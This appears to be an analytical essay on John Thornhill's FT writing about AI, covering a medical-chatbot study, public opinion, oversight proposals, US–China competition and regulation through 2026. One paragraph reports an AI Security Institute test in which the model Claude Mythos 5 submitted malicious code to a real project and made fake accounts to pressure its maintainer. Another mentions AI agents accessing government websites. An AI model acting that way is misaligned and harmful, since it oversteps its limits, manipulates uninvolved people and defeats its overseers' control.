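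Four months before the bubble column, Thornhill (2025) wrote in *We are the gremlins in the AI machine* about a possible reason for slow returns, that people may not get the results a machine can produce. Bangor University's research listing dates the column to 26 June 2025 and describes it as an article on a study by Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues. The study came out in Nature Medicine on 9 February 2026, so Thornhill was writing about an earlier version.

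Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about an illness. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*. Doctors wrote scenarios covering ten conditions, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and told the others to use any other method, which for most meant a search engine. All participants had to say what the condition probably was and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots.

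Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives the main results.

| Who answered | Named the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 95% | over 56% |
| Person with a chatbot | under 35% | about 44% |
| Person using a search engine | over 40% | not given |

The chatbots could give the right answer far more often than their users reached it, partly because people gave information slowly and left details out, and some ignored a correct diagnosis. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that users gave incomplete or wrong details and chatbots sometimes gave misleading replies, according to Nature Asia (2026). In one scenario, about a dangerous bleed around the brain, a participant wrote of suddenly having "the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised getting help at once. Another participant given the same scenario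 wrote "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and advised resting in a dark room.

Thornhill's headline blames us, which is largely fair when the task was naming the condition. The chatbots alone failed 5% of the time, and adding a person raised the failure rate to over 65%. The blame is much less fair when the task was choosing an action. The chatbots alone were wrong in nearly 44% of cases, and adding a person raised that only to about 56%, so most of the failures would probably have happened even if users had described everything perfectly. The headache example also looks more like the chatbot's fault than the user's, because a doctor who hears "terrible headache" asks how quickly it came on.

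In the comparison with search engines, the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) says that chatbot users did no better than the control group, while Science News reports that they did worse. These can both be true if chatbot users were worse at naming the condition but about equal at choosing what to do. Either way, a tool that could identify the condition 95% of the time gave its users no advantage over a search engine.

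The study's participants weren't ill, and people in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. The chatbots date from late 2024, so the 35% doesn't measure current ones. Still, giving chatbots more medical knowledge wouldn't by itself solve a communication problem, and developers can't easily test for that problem without real people. Blackburn, writing for the British Medical Association, reports that the chatbots did far worse with humans than with other chatbots playing the patient. The Oxford researchers therefore want AI systems to go through something like a clinical trial before release. The stakes are already large because ChatGPT receives more than 40 million health questions a day.

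The study shows that an accurate exam score can still poorly predict how useful an AI system will be. This is a narrower question than whether AI is overhyped, but the finding might also interest buyers of AI shares.

### An unsigned article on public opinion

It is unclear whether Thornhill wrote *AI has an awful image problem*, the article that defends the Luddites. It probably appeared around 13 April 2026, because it cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) summarised on that date.

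The Index found that 73% of AI experts expect AI to have a good effect on people's jobs, against 23% of the US public. Some of the other 77% of the public may be unsure or expect little change. The experts know more about the technology, but they also tend to have jobs that benefit from it, so their optimism doesn't come only from knowledge. Young people are especially hostile. In an NBC poll, AI's net favourability (the share with a positive view minus the share with a negative one) was minus 44 among American voters aged 18 to 34.

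Besides the prospect of more responsive federal regulation, the article gives three main reasons why opinion may change. First, AI could lead to new discoveries and businesses as well as cheaper versions of existing ones, which James Manyika of Google describes as "the industrial revolution plus the Enlightenment". Second, more people are finding it useful, and generative AI reached 53% of the population in the countries surveyed within three years. Third, higher productivity could pay for more redistribution. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests that growth used to be hard and redistribution relatively easy, and that AI might reverse this.

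The argument from use is the weakest, because people can use something every day and still resent it, as many do with social media. Amodei's point makes the third reason less comforting, because if redistribution becomes the hard part, faster growth won't improve AI's image among people who see none of the money. The article itself concludes that taxes may have to move from income to capital.

### Between enthusiasm and alarm

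The podcast Keen On introduced Thornhill as someone who distinguishes truth from fiction in "AI hysteria". In the bubble column he does this mostly by separating the technology from its price, so he can share Wolfram's excitement about science and still think investors are paying too much. This makes him a moderate without committing him to a forecast halfway between those of the enthusiasts and the pessimists. It also makes him hard to prove wrong, because he says there are probably two bubbles, one financial and one industrial, but does not say when either will burst. He could cite a crash as confirmation of the first and busy data centres as confirmation of the second.

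## Columns on policy: who should oversee AI?

Two and a half months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Thornhill (2022) asked in *Smarter machines risk creating dumber humans* how closely society should control foundation models. Few of his later policy columns appear outside the FT's paywall with his name on them, and several from 2025 and 2026 that are likely his have no visible author.

### Trials and a review board

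The immediate dispute in September 2022 was over access to powerful models. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI limited theirs to known users, while Meta and the research group EleutherAI shared theirs more widely. Wider access helps outside experts find flaws and bias, but it also helps people who want to misuse a model. Thornhill describes this tension without resolving it. He leaves out one reason for caution. A company can always loosen its restrictions later, but it can't take back a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) once it has published them.

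Carissa Véliz of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI was the column's main critic of the technology. She feared biased outputs, threats to privacy and a flood of fake information, which she compared to counterfeit money some months before Dennett did. She proposed testing foundation models in randomised controlled trials before release, as drug companies do with medicines.

Such a trial works when researchers can give a product to some people, withhold it from others and compare a definite result. The study of medical chatbots by Bean, Payne and colleagues did this for a single use, but newer models were on sale by the time it came out. Fake information is even harder to test, because if it floods the internet, the control group will see it too. Trials would therefore suit harms to individual users doing a known task, but would miss some of what worried Véliz.

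The Stanford Institute for Human-Centred AI proposed an expert review board to set norms, share good practice and agree standard access rules before developers released their models. Thornhill backs the general idea and concludes that until these models have effective collective governance, "it is far from clear that democracy will win" its race with disruption. The column offers much less support for his headline claim about dumber humans, since bias, fraud and lost privacy can harm people without making them less intelligent.

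SambaNova Systems, a start-up that helps clients deploy AI, hosts the free reprint on its website. The column's two enthusiasts are SambaNova's co-founder Kunle Olukotun and an executive at the Hungarian bank OTP, which is working with SambaNova. The byline, date and FT copyright line leave little doubt that the text is genuine. Thornhill gives the critics plenty of space, but everything he reports about commercial benefits comes from one supplier and its client.

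### Protection from companies and from the state

*AI desperately needs more adult supervision* appeared on 14 May 2026, according to a list of FT headlines on the site QOSHE. Thornhill may well have written it, but the list doesn't name authors. Its theme fits his 2023 call for independent auditors. It also came out on a Thursday, his usual day, though this is weak evidence because an FT guest article on AI came out on a Thursday two weeks later. Without a byline, the article can't be counted as his. The same is true of *In praise of tech troublemakers* (30 April), about workers who feel responsible for preventing AI's most dangerous uses, and *The unlikely alliance pushing an AI sovereign wealth fund* (11 June), about sharing the gains from AI.

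According to a short summary on AI Directory, a site that lists AI tools, the May article argues that the court fight between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman shows why the laboratories shouldn't police themselves. The US government has left them with fewer restrictions than some everyday businesses face, while Anthropic's model Claude Mythos can find thousands of security weaknesses in software. The article proposes independent institutions that can step in when a danger is serious, but that also stop governments from taking full control of advanced AI.

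The court case is weak evidence for this because a quarrel between two rich men about a company's past reveals little about whether its safety rules work. Musk also lost, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reported. The guest article, the Financial Times' *How to close AI’s accountability loophole* (28 May 2026), has a better example. In February Anthropic softened its commitment to guarantee safety measures before release, explaining that without rules for everyone, developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic talks about safety more than most companies, so competition will probably put at least as much pressure on others.

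Events also gave people reason to fear the state. Only about 50 companies had access to Mythos that spring, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend it to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The administration was also defending in court its attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes. At the same time, the administration was working to spread Mythos through the rest of government. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) explained in "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld". The US government had very few general rules for AI companies, but it could still act harshly against one of them, and such action is harder for a company to plan for than a published rule.

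The guest article's credit line describes a former head of the national AI office under Joe Biden who was ambassador to the OECD from 2009 to 2012, which fits Karen Kornbluh. She wants elected officials to set the rules, whereas the May article stresses protection from the state. The two positions are closer than they look, because an independent body gets its powers and budget from a legislature. Elected politicians could set the aims and leave individual cases to experts, roughly as many countries do with central banks.

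The hard part is keeping such a body independent afterwards. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the US government has twice renamed its AI testing centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that it still belongs to the Commerce Department. Public ownership of AI companies could make independence even harder. If a sovereign wealth fund held shares in these companies, the government could lose money when its regulator restricted them.

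### China, chips and Europe

Thornhill's views on Europe are easier to establish, because The Week's *Europe* quotes him by name. He thinks the continent has excellent scientists and lively young companies but lacks a venture capital "money-mobilization machine" like America's. He welcomes new European Commission legislation to encourage investment in data centres and chipmaking. He doubts that Europe can do without American technology soon, or win a fight with the Trump administration, but he is glad to see it "finally flicking the switch from defensive regulation to creative innovation."

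That position can be reconciled with his call for auditors with power over AI companies if the auditors concentrate on the few developers of the most powerful models and leave ordinary start-ups alone, though the passage in The Week doesn't make that distinction. The switch to innovation is incomplete, because the Commission's plans include a compulsory system for scoring the safety of foreign technology, which some entrepreneurs call "another invisible compliance tax".

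He may be right to want venture capital for European start-ups, but it would probably help Sifted too, so his connection with Sifted matters more here than in the bubble column.

No signed Thornhill column on DeepSeek or chip controls seems to be freely available. The closest match is the Financial Times' *The US may be running the wrong AI race*, which the paper's Chinese site published in English, without a byline, in early December 2025. It cites a count by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in which China leads high-impact research in 66 of 74 technologies and the US leads in the other eight. China's share of the most cited papers rose from 6% in 2005 to 48% in 2025, while America's fell from 43% to 9%. The article sensibly adds that published research doesn't automatically become working technology.

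Its main argument is about two ways of selling AI. The big American companies mostly build huge models and keep the weights private, while Chinese companies favour smaller, cheaper models with open weights that developers can adapt. Michael Power, a former strategist at the investment firm Ninety One, calls the American approach a "catastrophic strategic error".

Events since then have partly supported him. According to the German broadcaster DW, China's lag in top-tier AI had shrunk from up to five years to a few months by the summer of 2026. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expects open-source models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, and Mozilla's technology chief says cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work.

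Those two figures also show how American companies could lose most users but keep most of the revenue. If companies send 95 queries to a model that charges $1 each and five to one that charges $50, the cheap model earns $95 and the expensive one $250, or 72% of the total. If the expensive model charged only $10, its share would fall to about a third. So whether the US is running the wrong race depends a good deal on how much more customers will pay for the best model.

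The unsigned article also says that US export controls pushed Chinese companies towards small models by denying them the best chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* goes further and suggests that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* defends them, provided the US can stop large-scale smuggling and prevent the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC from producing a viable substitute. Both could be partly right, because engineers who are short of chips learn to use them efficiently but would still do better with more. The Business Times article "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double if it loses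 all access to overseas data centres. That supports CSIS's view, at least for the largest models.

### What governments had done by December 2026

| Proposal | Made by | Nearest government action |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before release | Véliz, in Thornhill, 2022 | The UK tests advanced models; the US dropped an order on testing |
| Expert review board | Stanford, in Thornhill, 2022 | The US endorsed audits by companies' own boards |
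| Independent bodies with power to audit and restrict | Thornhill, March 2023 | The EU gave the Commission powers over AI companies |
| International laboratory | Hogarth, backed by Thornhill, April 2023 | The US and China agreed to a dialogue |
| Institutions independent of companies and the state | Unsigned FT article, May 2026 | The UK's AI Security Institute, though it belongs to a government department |

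The US came closer to testing advanced AI models in 2023 than in 2026. In October 2023, Biden signed an order telling agencies to test the most advanced models, and days later 28 countries agreed at Bletchley Park in England to cooperate on the risks. Trump revoked Biden's order. On 21 May 2026, a week after the article on adult supervision, the White House scrapped a milder order that would have standardised safety tests before release. On 29 September, the heads of the largest companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), it leaves audits to the companies' boards and gives no public authority the right to receive reports or impose penalties. The commitment is close to the opposite of what Thornhill recommended in 2023.

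Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from outside the companies. During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, as the UK AI Security Institute (October 2026) reported in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident". The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It says no harm resulted. The testers learned something important about the model, but they also exposed a stranger to it, so they need supervision too.

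The EU passed its AI Act in May 2024. Article 101 lets the Commission fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15mn, whichever is higher. The original timetable set August 2026 as the start date for that power. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI. The Act comes closest to Thornhill's auditor with powers, although the Commission is independent of the companies but not of politics.

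American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. In September the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026). The channel is useful, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). Kornbluh reports that he also said in China that the US opposes "anything to control" the technology.

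Thornhill's policy writing is mostly recommendations, which later events can't prove true or false. But in the "red flags" column, which The Irish Times (2023) reprinted, he made one fairly clear forecast, warning that companies could "expect a far fiercer public backlash" unless they credibly proved that their models served humanity's interests. The public has since become very distrustful of AI, so the forecast looks good, although people worried about their jobs might have turned against the industry even if companies had offered that proof. His doubt in 2022 that democracy would win its race also looks reasonable, at least in the US.

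### Would independent oversight work?

One objection to independent bodies is that they are too weak. A tester that needs a company's permission to see a model has a reason to soften its criticism, and the British government set up its institute without legal power to block a release. Giving such a body more power means defeating the companies politically. An FT article republished by Female Invest as *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* says shareholders don't always defeat democracy, "but that's the way to bet on it." The May guest article supports this with figures. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its industry allies spent over $100mn on political campaigns to stop states from regulating AI, including at least $3mn on defeating a candidate for Congress who had helped to write New York's safety law. Colorado weakened its own law after the Justice Department joined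 a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI.

Legislatures have sometimes prevailed over other industries. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves the construction of power stations, inspects them and requires reports of incidents, and operators are liable for accidents even when they aren't at fault. The guest article concedes that such purpose-built regimes are often slow and "frequently captured" by the industries they regulate. A powerful regulator could probably restrain AI companies if they failed to prevent its creation, so this objection is mostly about politics. Thornhill's readable columns contain little about how to create one.

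Other opponents say any rule on American companies helps China. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, has argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that companies selling to the military promoted this argument, and that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800mn in 2021 to $1.8bn in 2024. The companies' commercial interest is a reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it.

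How much a rule reduces a company's lead depends on what it delays. Suppose an American company is six months ahead and must spend a month testing each model before release. If it keeps training the next model in the meantime, every release comes a month late, and the lead falls to five months and stays there. But if training has to stop during each test and the company releases three models a year, it loses three months a year, and its lead is gone in two years. A test that allows training to continue seems worth the one-month delay if it finds a serious danger. Sudden government action against one company can also help its rivals. According to the standfirst of an FT article of 15 June 2026, Washington's suspension of access to Mythos had strengthened Beijing's pitch for its own models.

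Martin Wolf, the FT's chief economics commentator, is more pessimistic about regulation. In a June 2026 column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, he writes that AI is definitely dangerous and that governments should try to regulate it but will probably fail. He follows the historian Niall Ferguson, who sees one arms race among a few companies and another between the US and China. Ferguson thinks the US won't restrain its companies while it fears China, so the two countries have to reach an agreement first. Wolf therefore proposes starting with an AI disarmament treaty.

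If Ferguson is right, Thornhill's auditors could exist in the US but would never get permission to restrict a leading laboratory. Ferguson's argument goes too far for rules in general, since the EU, Colorado and New York all legislated without a treaty. It is more convincing for rules that would slow the most advanced American models, and those are the models Thornhill's auditors would need the power to restrict.

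Wolf returned to the subject a week later in the Financial Times with *We have to manage the AI revolution*, which quotes a post by Anthropic saying that slowing the technology down, if it were possible, would "likely be a good thing". On 21 September The Irish Times published "'I told you so' will be too late when it comes to AI", a plea to slow AI innovation. The page names no author, but the piece is probably Wolf's as well. Its standfirst calls a slowdown practically and politically hard but "the right decision". Thornhill's signed columns from 2023 recommend auditors and an international agency but don't call for a slowdown.

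The best argument for going further is that a test before release can come too late. According to Görgen, OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the securities regulator in the middle of the year. Faster progress also makes each audit less useful. Kornbluh cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI does more of the work. If an audit takes six months and the pace of progress doubles, the audited model will be twice as far behind the latest one when the audit ends.

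An auditor with the power to restrict use could still hold back a dangerous model without delaying harmless ones, whereas a general slowdown would also postpone new medicines. If a few models are dangerous in themselves, Thornhill's approach is better because it would delay fewer benefits and governments could start sooner. But Wolf also worries about widespread disruption. Auditing would help much less with that, because every model could pass its test while the combined changes came too fast for courts, schools and employers to cope.
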